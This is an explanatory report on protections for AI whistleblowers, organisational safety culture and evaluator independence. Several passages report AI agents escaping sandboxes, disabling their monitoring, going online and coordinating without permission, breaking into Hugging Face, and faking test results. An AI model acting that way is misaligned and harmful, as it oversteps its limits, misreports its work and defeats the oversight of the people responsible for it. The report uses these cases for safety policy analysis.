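A public resignation draws attention that an internal memo rarely gets. It is also more believable than an anonymous complaint, because the person has given up a job and usually some unvested shares. Someone in Coxon's position no longer needs a manager's approval to speak to journalists or legislators, and no longer has to worry about appraisals.

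By leaving, Coxon lost access to Anthropic's unreleased models and test results, and can no longer argue about them in the meetings where the company makes its decisions. A former employee's knowledge also goes out of date quickly when a company releases several models a year. Confidentiality duties usually continue after someone leaves, so the public may hear that a researcher is alarmed without seeing the evidence.

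An employee can resign in protest only once, but one who stays can object to the next model too. Threatening to resign can be more effective than resigning, particularly when many colleagues make the threat together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. A lone researcher has much less leverage, and if the company can replace her within a month with someone less worried, it may face less opposition to its next decision.

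## What the law does for people who report danger

American employers can usually dismiss staff for any reason that the law does not forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid them to punish anyone who learns of wrongdoing or danger and reports it to a person able to act on it. Most protect only reports of lawbreaking, which leaves out much of what worries AI researchers, since few laws limit how dangerous a model may be. California filled part of the gap with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026.

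### Who SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties. Outsiders can't always tell which companies qualify. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have crossed the computing threshold.

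SB 53 gives the strongest protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report a catastrophic danger, even if nobody has broken a law. Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations, now including violations of SB 53 such as a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk.

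It is unclear how many people count as covered employees. LawAI thinks the term could include anyone who works on information security, because some model thefts count as critical safety incidents. But a court could limit it to the few people who deal directly with catastrophic risks.

The law does not cover contractors. Legislators removed them from the bill in September 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis written for the final votes. Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that protection for outside evaluators was also dropped late in the process. Frontier developers often hire contractors to test models, so the law excludes some of the people most likely to find a problem. A contractor who had worked full-time for one company for years could still argue in court that she was an employee.

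### Which dangers count

A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

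- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

A cyberattack that a person directs does not count under the second of these, however large. LawAI also notes that hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not qualify, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers serious danger to even one person. An OpenAI employee who foresaw the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would have been worried about the right kind of event, but she would also have needed grounds to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

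The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, so she can be protected even if she is wrong. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, expects companies to contest every qualifying word in the definition, which would make lawsuits long and expensive. An employee who has to estimate casualties before she knows whether she can safely speak may well keep quiet.

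### Where a report can go

SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Luskin points out that a "federal authority" may or may not include a member of Congress. California's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports, but SB 53 doesn't list it as a recipient of employees' warnings about danger. Employees can still report legal violations to it under the general law.

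The California Labor Code lets covered employees use the Attorney General's existing hotline, which must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review. From 2027 the Attorney General must also give legislators a yearly summary of the reports, without names.

Large developers must run an internal channel that lets covered employees report danger anonymously. Every month, they must update the person who made a report on the progress of the investigation. Every quarter, they must share reports and responses with officers and directors, excluding anyone accused in the report. The monthly updates are an improvement on OpenAI's 2025 arrangements, which had no deadlines. But with quarterly sharing, a report about a model could reach the directors after the company has released it.

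Under SB 53, an employee can use the internal reporting channel if she believes "in good faith" that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe it. The law doesn't expressly forbid the company from trying to identify her. LawAI warns that an employee who meets only the good-faith standard would have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished her.

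### What a dismissed employee can win

An employee who sues must first show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. If her report was one of three reasons, the company would need to show that the other two were enough.

She can also ask for a temporary court order against the retaliation while the case continues. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would discourage other employees from speaking up, and the order stays in force if the company appeals. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

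The fixed penalties for retaliation are small. A company that retaliates owes the employee up to $10,000 per violation under the general law, while a large developer that breaks its own safety framework can owe up to $1 million. Luskin criticises SB 53 for not specifying back pay or compensation. However, an employee can also sue for wrongful discharge under California's court-made law, which she thinks gives AI staff significant rights without having to meet SB 53's thresholds.

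### An engineer with a fear but no proof of a breach

Suppose an evaluation engineer at a large developer finds that a new model switched off its monitoring in 3 of 200 tests and then tried to break into other computers. The company plans to connect the model to its customers' systems next week, and some of those customers run power grids. She fears the model could launch an attack that no human ordered and cause billions in damage. Her manager thinks the tests were unrealistic. The company has followed its published rules, so she has no legal breach to report.

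| Who receives her report | If she is an employee | If she is a contractor |
|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | Protected, if she has reasonable cause to expect harm on that scale | Not protected by SB 53 |
| A journalist | Not protected | Not protected |
| An outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected |

Small changes in the facts would change these results. If the engineer expected $500 million of damage and no casualties, the employee would lose her protection too. If the company had published a false account of the tests, any employee who found out could report it to the state, whatever her job. An employee worried about a danger would therefore have a reason to look for a breach, even one that mattered less than the danger. A contractor who works through a staffing agency might also be able to claim against the AI company under the general law, but only if she had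 reported a breach.

The third row matters most to staff whose job includes talking to evaluators. One of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 said this was part of his job.

### The former xAI engineer's lawsuit

On 9 June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court. Kim alleges that his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected his efforts to build safety measures into the chatbot Grok and abruptly dismissed him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. Neither company had responded to the claims when Claims Journal published the Reuters report *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), two days after he sued.

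SB 53 was not yet in force when Kim lost his job. Under California's older law, an employee who reports a danger has to connect it to a breach of the law. That may be why he alleged in his complaint that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts".

### European law and the AI Office's reporting tool

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 protects many people besides employees. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* lists suppliers, shareholders, board members, unpaid advisers and evaluation providers among them. If someone is treated badly after reporting a breach, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason. A whistleblower can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger.

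The Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, not danger in general. Reports of danger may still qualify, because the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The engineer could argue that ignoring her test results was a breach. The Directive has applied to reports about the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

The EU AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can send it encrypted, anonymous reports in any official EU language, and the Office can ask them questions without learning who they are. Ganz and Koch suggest that American staff might use it if their own government offers no channel with comparable expertise. They would be taking a risk, because SB 53 doesn't list foreign authorities among the recipients of protected reports, and European rules would probably not help someone whose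 American employer fired her in San Francisco.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. In June 2026 he and Democratic Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress normally passes. A wider draft law on AI from the same month, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower section. All three were still proposals in August, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged Congress to strengthen them.

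Grassley's bill would protect contractors as well as employees. They could report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of casualties. They could make these reports to members of Congress, among others. A dismissed employee could get her job back, along with compensation and twice her lost pay. Companies could not force such disputes into private arbitration.

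The hypothetical engineer would probably be better off under this bill, particularly as a contractor. But the bill covers a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to it. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Congress delete this condition, because a company could call almost any response appropriate. The engineer's manager looked at her results before dismissing them, and the company would surely argue in court that this was an appropriate response.

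Their paper, published jointly by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and a research group called CARMA, also recommends that Congress:

- cover the staff of outside evaluators
- state that compensation includes lost equity
- protect employees whose visas depend on their jobs
- presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, unless the employer proves otherwise
- fine companies up to 1% of their worldwide revenue for each violation

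The visa proposal deals with a threat that back pay can't remedy, since a foreign researcher who loses her job may have to leave the country before her case is heard.

AIWI's 2026 publications differ on whether the law should protect people who go public. Gitau and colleagues would protect them if other reports had failed or the danger was imminent and serious. In their guide *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) advise against such protection because it would be unprecedented in the United States. There is some precedent for government staff, however. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal whom the government had fired for telling a reporter about cuts to security on flights.

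### Trade secrets, security and false alarms

California's chamber of commerce and two technology associations opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. They argued that the general whistleblower law was enough and that "danger" was too subjective a test, because researchers doing new work often disagree about what is risky. An engineer who reports a danger and a manager who disagrees could both be sincere, and a law that protects people who give such warnings will sometimes protect someone who is mistaken.

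Statutes discourage mistaken reports partly by requiring people to have reasonable grounds for what they report. A mistaken report made confidentially to an authority also does much less harm than one in a newspaper. SB 53's casualty threshold screens out more false alarms, but also accurate warnings about smaller disasters.

The need for secrecy is a more serious objection to whistleblower protection in AI than in most industries. A report that explains how to get weapon instructions out of a model could help someone build a weapon. SB 53 protects disclosure only to a short list of recipients and exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. State officials must also "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before sending a report to another agency. Companies still have to trust the state to keep the reports safe.

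The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter protects people, including contractors, from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer doesn't suspect a violation, so although SB 53 would stop her employer from dismissing her for telling the Attorney General, it is less clear that she would be safe from a trade-secret lawsuit.

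### Who uncovers corporate fraud

There is much more evidence on how useful whistleblowers are in finance than in AI. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than the companies' auditors (10%) or the financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (7%).

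In 82% of cases where an employee's name became public, the employee reported being dismissed, quitting under pressure or having their responsibilities changed significantly as a result. People who stayed anonymous may have fared better, so the figure probably overstates the risk for whistleblowers as a whole.

Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The likeliest reason is that health companies often bill the government, and American law lets a private person who exposes fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Other differences between health care and other industries could also contribute, but the gap is large.

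Congress created a similar incentive for securities fraud in 2010. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, an average of about $5 million. One person received $279 million, so a typical award is far smaller than the average. The programme also attracts many weak reports. In its 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and made awards to 47 people.

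SB 53 offers no awards, but staff at AI companies can use the SEC's programme if their employer has misled investors, for instance about safety test results.

### Whether an award could make up for lost equity

Suppose California added an award scheme modelled on the SEC's. The figures in this example are invented, except for the top SEC rate and the pay data behind the equity figure. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. At that rate, three years of unvested grants would be worth about $840,000.

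| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Unvested equity | $840,000 |
| Chance that reporting costs her the equity | 50% |
| Chance that the report leads to a fine | 20% |
| Her share of the fine | 30% |

Her expected loss is $420,000. With a fine of $1 million, SB 53's maximum for one violation, her expected award is only $60,000 (0.2 × 0.3 × $1 million). The fine would have to reach $7 million for her to break even. For someone with $10 million in unvested equity, it would have to be about $83 million.

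Fines linked to revenue could be that large. Under AIWI's proposed maximum of 1% of revenue, a company with $20 billion in revenue would owe up to $200 million, and a fine of that size would make the expected award $12 million. The calculation leaves out lost salary, damage to her career and anything she might win in court. Courts have not settled whether employees can recover unvested equity, so a clear rule might help her as much as an award would.

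The engineer in the invented case would not receive an award, because her employer has broken no law and so there would be no fine to share.

### Whether insiders expect the government to act

An employee also has to believe that the authorities will understand her report. Ganz and Koch report that when AIWI surveyed staff at frontier developers, every respondent was "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that the government would understand and act on their concerns. They don't give the number of respondents, which greatly affects how much the survey can show about staff as a whole. If a random sample of 10 people included nobody who was confident, up to about 26% of all staff could still be confident, at the usual 95% level of certainty. With 100 people, the limit would be about 3%.

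The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey sample wasn't random. The initiative invited current and former staff to fill in an anonymous online questionnaire, and people with grievances may have been more likely to do so. One respondent, in the initiative's paraphrase, wouldn't try to contact a regulator without knowing the right person or agency.

Ganz and Koch recommend that agencies that receive reports about AI have technical experts available, acknowledge each report by a fixed deadline and publish figures on outcomes. The EU's Directive already requires an acknowledgement within seven days and a substantive response within three months. SB 53 sets no such deadlines for California's Attorney General, whose office announced after the law passed that it was hiring an AI expert.

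## How organisational culture weakens or supports safety checks

Most warnings inside a company never reach a regulator or a court. Someone mentions an odd test result to a colleague, who looks into it or tells her not to worry. The colleague's response depends partly on the organisation's safety culture, meaning the shared habits that shape how people treat risk when no rule or superior is forcing them. Nuclear experts popularised the phrase after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now includes a provision for developers to promote a healthy risk culture.

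If people treat every accident as proof of a bad organisational culture, the concept can't be used to predict anything. Researchers have described narrower mechanisms that can be used to make predictions before an accident happens.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber rings should have sealed. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and this was the coldest day on which a shuttle had launched.

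Engineers had known since 1981 that hot gas sometimes damaged the O-rings in the space shuttle's boosters, although the design allowed for no damage. Each time they found damage, they studied it, concluded that a safety margin remained and recorded it as an acceptable risk. When a later flight came back with worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that managers mostly followed NASA's rules, which let them approve a little more damage each time, and she rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

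This looked reasonable because shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew. But even if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 safe flights would still happen about 38% of the time. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that NASA's managers put the risk at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA officials objected that the rings had been damaged on warm days too. Thiokol's managers then met privately and reversed the recommendation. The link between cold and damage became obvious when investigators later added the undamaged flights to the comparison. Heat had damaged the rings on all four of the coolest launches but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference,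 a split like that would occur less than 1% of the time.

If Vaughan is right, there will be a long written record of exceptions, each slightly larger than the last and each approved by the proper people, and a newcomer will find the latest exception more alarming than the staff do. NASA came to accept foam strikes in much the same way before it lost the shuttle Columbia.

### Production pressure

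Production pressure is the influence of deadlines, costs and sales on safety decisions. NASA had planned to fly 24 shuttle missions a year by 1990, but managed only nine in 1985. On the eve of the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers, who were used to having to prove that flying was safe, felt they had to prove that it was unsafe.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in 1997 that organisations drift towards the limits of safe operation because people notice savings immediately but don't notice the safety margin shrinking until it is gone. A manager who cuts a two-week test to one week saves a week, and usually nothing goes wrong.

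If production pressure is the problem, safety checks should get shorter as a deadline approaches and lengthen again when the deadline is postponed. OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in 2024 fits the first half of this pattern. Staff had one week for safety tests, and the company sent out invitations to the launch party before testing began, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which relays a Washington Post report. More time would help a team like that, but it would help much less with engineers who had come to regard the danger as normal, because they wouldn't know what to spend the time on.

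### Why better hospital teams reported more errors

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, now a professor at Harvard Business School, compared eight hospital units and found that those with better leadership and working relationships had higher recorded rates of medication errors. She had expected lower rates, and concluded that nurses in these units were more willing to admit and discuss mistakes. She later used the term psychological safety for a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with each other, such as admitting an error or questioning the boss.

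Suppose one team makes 20 errors a month and reports 80% of them, while another makes 40 and reports 20%. The first team's records show 16 errors and the second team's show eight, so the second team looks safer even though it makes twice as many errors.

If Edmondson is right, reports will rise when a manager starts to welcome them, even if the true number of errors is falling, and investigators will find after an accident that some people knew about the danger and said nothing. Her sample of eight units was small, though many later studies have linked psychological safety to learning in teams. But speaking up is only useful if someone acts on it. Thiokol's engineers spoke up the night before the launch, and their managers overruled them.

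### High reliability and normal accidents

In the 1980s researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers. The researchers called these high reliability organisations. Staff treated small faults as signs of larger ones, kept backups that looked wasteful, and in an emergency deferred to whoever knew most, regardless of rank. On the carrier Carl Vinson, a sailor reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted airborne planes to bases on land until someone found the tool, and commended the sailor at a ceremony the next day.

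Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, however well they are managed. In these systems, the parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and trouble spreads too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices can add to the danger because they add more parts that can interact. In 1966 a metal plate that engineers had added to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as a safety measure came loose, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown.

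The political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's normal accident theory against the Berkeley researchers' high reliability theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found so many near-disasters, in organisations with strict discipline and plenty of backups, that he sided mostly with Perrow. Defenders of high reliability theory can reply that none of those incidents set off a nuclear explosion. The dispute is hard to settle because Perrow did not say how often accidents should happen, so a long safe record could always be luck. The Berkeley researchers, for their part, chose organisations that were already successful, so they could not tell whether others with the same habits had failed.

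The theories lead to different remedies. A company that believed the Berkeley researchers would train its staff to notice and report small faults, while one that believed Perrow would run fewer tests at once, cut the connections between them, or skip the most dangerous ones.

### How nuclear operators inspect each other

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. American utilities realised that another accident, even at the worst-run plant, could turn the public and the government against all of them. By the end of that year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose history Joseph Rees tells in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

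Roughly every two years, a team of about 20 people spends two weeks at each plant. Some work for the institute, and others are experienced operators on loan from other companies, who know from their own plants where to look for trouble. The team watches people work as well as reading documents, and the institute then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It has traditionally shared the ratings with the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, so those whose plants did badly had to face peers who knew it. There is also a financial incentive, because the industry's mutual insurer requires membership of the institute and has considered the ratings when setting premiums.

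Peer pressure did not always work by itself. At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, the institute was most persuasive after the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in March 1987 because control room staff had been sleeping on duty. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years before the closure. Early in 1988 it told the plant's owner that its leadership was to blame, and both the chairman and the president soon left.

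Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from roughly seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. The regulator tightened its own rules over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the institute. Both the regulator and the institute missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining.

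AI companies share some of the utilities' reasons to cooperate, since a disaster at one could bring strict laws for all. But most utilities in the 1980s were local monopolies and lost little by helping each other, whereas frontier AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. An inspector on loan from Google would learn things at Anthropic that would be useful to Google, and a company could gain business from a rival's setback. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 and published the results, but neither inspected how the other was run.

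American antitrust law is another obstacle, because it forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding to protect public safety. If AI companies agreed that none would release a model until inspectors from its rivals had approved it, a court might treat that as an agreement to limit supply. Sharing descriptions of accidents would be less risky, especially through an independent body that excluded prices and launch dates. Congress could also exempt such agreements, or a regulator could require the inspections.

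The insurance would also be hard to copy. Federal rules require American reactor owners to carry it, so they cannot simply ignore an insurer's demands. AI developers face no equivalent federal requirement.

### The Hugging Face breach

According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, and the executives answered that testing had to keep to the release schedule. The employees said the company took no extra security measures afterwards, according to 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of that article. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said OpenAI took every safety report seriously but recognised that it needed to improve faster. Some staff had raised similar concerns about security practices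 before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026).

OpenAI's staff also had several chances to notice the problem as it developed. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
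| Late May | An agent exchanging messages with others and going online without permission | No effective response before July |
| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to a test of the models' hacking skills | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert, after agents had overloaded an internal service | Took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
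| 19 July | An alert about suspicious activity on OpenAI's own network | Began stopping the tests, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible.

Information also got lost inside the company. According to OpenAI, the staff who answered the June alert knew that agents were leaving each other messages, but the leaders of the 5 July response did not. They repaired the service without realising that agents which should have been working alone had begun to cooperate.

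Little independent evidence exists about these decisions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, with help from Redwood Research. The investigators took no payment. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material from their report. OpenAI's own investigation and planned changes were outside their remit. They could establish what the agents did, but the account of what staff knew and decided comes from OpenAI and journalists' sources.

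The case fits some of the theories better than others. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI employee told TIME that models had "broken out of sandboxes before" (closed test environments) and that the company always tried to patch the holes. The shuttle engineers treated damaged seals in a similar way, as a fault to fix and move on from. The executives' reported answer is a clear example of production pressure. Fear of speaking up explains less, since at least two people warned the executives, though others may have kept quiet.

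Perrow's theory also explains part of it. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, enough to form about 719,000 pairs. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. No team could have read them all as they appeared, and the investigators had to use AI for much of the reading.

OpenAI already used AI to monitor the written reasoning of many of its models during training, but had not switched the monitors on for these tests. Constantin reports that the company later replayed the records through its newer monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the replay probably overstates how well the earlier monitors would have done. Even so, they might have prevented the accident, which makes it a poor example of an unavoidable one.

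OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. It is also writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so staff would need evidence to keep a test running. In June, they had let one continue because they saw no need to stop it.

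The 30-minute rule could erode. If most alarms are false, tired responders may start to dismiss them quickly, which is how deviance becomes normal. An outsider could check for this by comparing how many severe alerts staff dismissed each month with how many they should have taken seriously. OpenAI has not published such figures. It told Congress that it was building automated shutdown systems but did not hand over its July logs, according to The Next Web (2026). Texas congressman Casar also wrote that the company had neither confirmed nor denied reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests.

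Monitoring and alert rules don't settle what happens when an employee's warning conflicts with a launch date. OpenAI accepted long delays to its research after the breach, which suggests that its priorities changed. But the danger was widely known by then, and only a few people had known about it when the two employees asked for better monitoring.

### Measuring culture

Staff surveys can cover specific events, such as whether a manager shortened a safety test in the past year to meet a launch date. Stephanie Morrow and colleagues (2014) compared survey answers from 63 American nuclear sites with the plants' records and found that sites with better survey scores tended to perform better on several safety measures. The comparison cannot show which caused which, since having few problems may lead staff to think well of their plant's culture.

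Employees who are afraid to object may also avoid surveys. Suppose 40 of 100 employees are afraid. If a quarter of them and three quarters of the others answer a survey, only 10 of the 55 replies will come from frightened employees. The survey would suggest that 18% of employees are afraid, when the true share is 40%. An outside firm that kept the answers secret from managers would probably get more replies, and asking the same questions every year would at least show whether fear was rising or falling.

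No frontier developer is known to publish regular survey results on safety. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey asked insiders about the government rather than about their employers' habits. The Next Web reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, urging companies to pause development in 2026, cited a petition signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI labs. The petition counts only worried employees who were willing to sign. Two watchdog groups compiled The OpenAI Files in 2025 from legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts (Fortune (2025)). It collects serious complaints but does not show how common they are.

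Near misses, mistakes or failures that could have caused serious harm but didn't, are much more common than disasters, so people can learn more from them. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. It removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for people who promptly report an accidental breach of the rules. Pilots therefore have a reason to report mistakes that nobody else saw.

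AI has no equivalent on that scale, though some records exist. METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. It wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies can also publish their own near misses, as OpenAI did in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It suspended internal access to a model after seeing failures that its tests had missed, then built new tests and monitoring before restoring limited access.

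Incident counts are a bad way to rank companies because a higher count can reflect greater willingness to report, as Edmondson found in hospitals. OpenAI has had more worrying incidents than its rivals, according to 杨's summary. Its models may behave worse, but it may also test more or disclose more. A better measure would be the share of incidents found by an auditor in a random sample of test records that staff had already reported. A team that had reported nine in ten would have a healthier culture than one that had reported two in ten, regardless of how many incidents each had.

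Turnover is easier to count. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune that departures in 2024 cut the company's staff working on the safety of very advanced AI from about 30 to about 16. Such figures are more informative when compared with turnover in the rest of the company, because rivals also try to hire people who have no complaint about safety. They should also separate resignations from dismissals and transfers. Percentages can mislead when teams are small, since two people leaving a team of 16 for family reasons would be a 12.5% loss.

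Reorganisations make safety headcounts even harder to interpret. When OpenAI reportedly broke up its preparedness team in July 2026, which the company disputes, work on biological and cyber risks moved into the teams that build the systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* points out that this can bring safety staff closer to the engineering, and that a central team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them. But the move can also leave safety staff answering to managers with launch dates to meet. The headcount would be the same either way, so it would help to ask the people who moved whether they can still delay a launch.

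## How outside evaluators are chosen, paid and given access

Staff surveys, incident counts and turnover figures are easier to believe when someone outside the company collects them. Outside evaluators, which test a developer's models or examine its safety practices, could do this, but they usually need the developer's permission. In many industries, the company being inspected also chooses and pays the inspector.

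### Four conditions of independence

An evaluator who relies on repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Suppose she earns $500,000 a year from a developer and expects five more years of work. A harsh report that ended the relationship would cost her $2.5 million. If her leniency has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost her $10 million in lost clients, a lenient report costs her $500,000 on average. An honest report would pay better only if the chance of exposure were above 25%.

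Money is only part of the problem. An evaluator's independence depends on four conditions:

- **Selection:** who picks the evaluator, and who can replace her.
- **Payment:** where her fee comes from, and whether it depends on what she finds.
- **Access:** what she can see, and who can take that access away.
- **Freedom to publish:** who decides what outsiders get to read.

An evaluator can meet some of these conditions and fail others. A government could choose and pay an evaluator who sees only the public version of a model. A charity could fund one who sees everything but is not allowed to publish any of it.

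### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on selection and payment comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

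As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a full set of readings at a textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably inventing their numbers.

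Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly put 233 of 473 factories under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
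4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges' re-checks found 59% over the limit. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings, compared with 19% of the re-checks, fell in a narrow band just below the limit, where a factory would pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

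Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly under the new ones. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The experiment's results are more hopeful, at least for auditors who were dishonest mostly because of how they were paid.

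About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for serious violations. More honest reports might have achieved little if the regulator had never acted on them.

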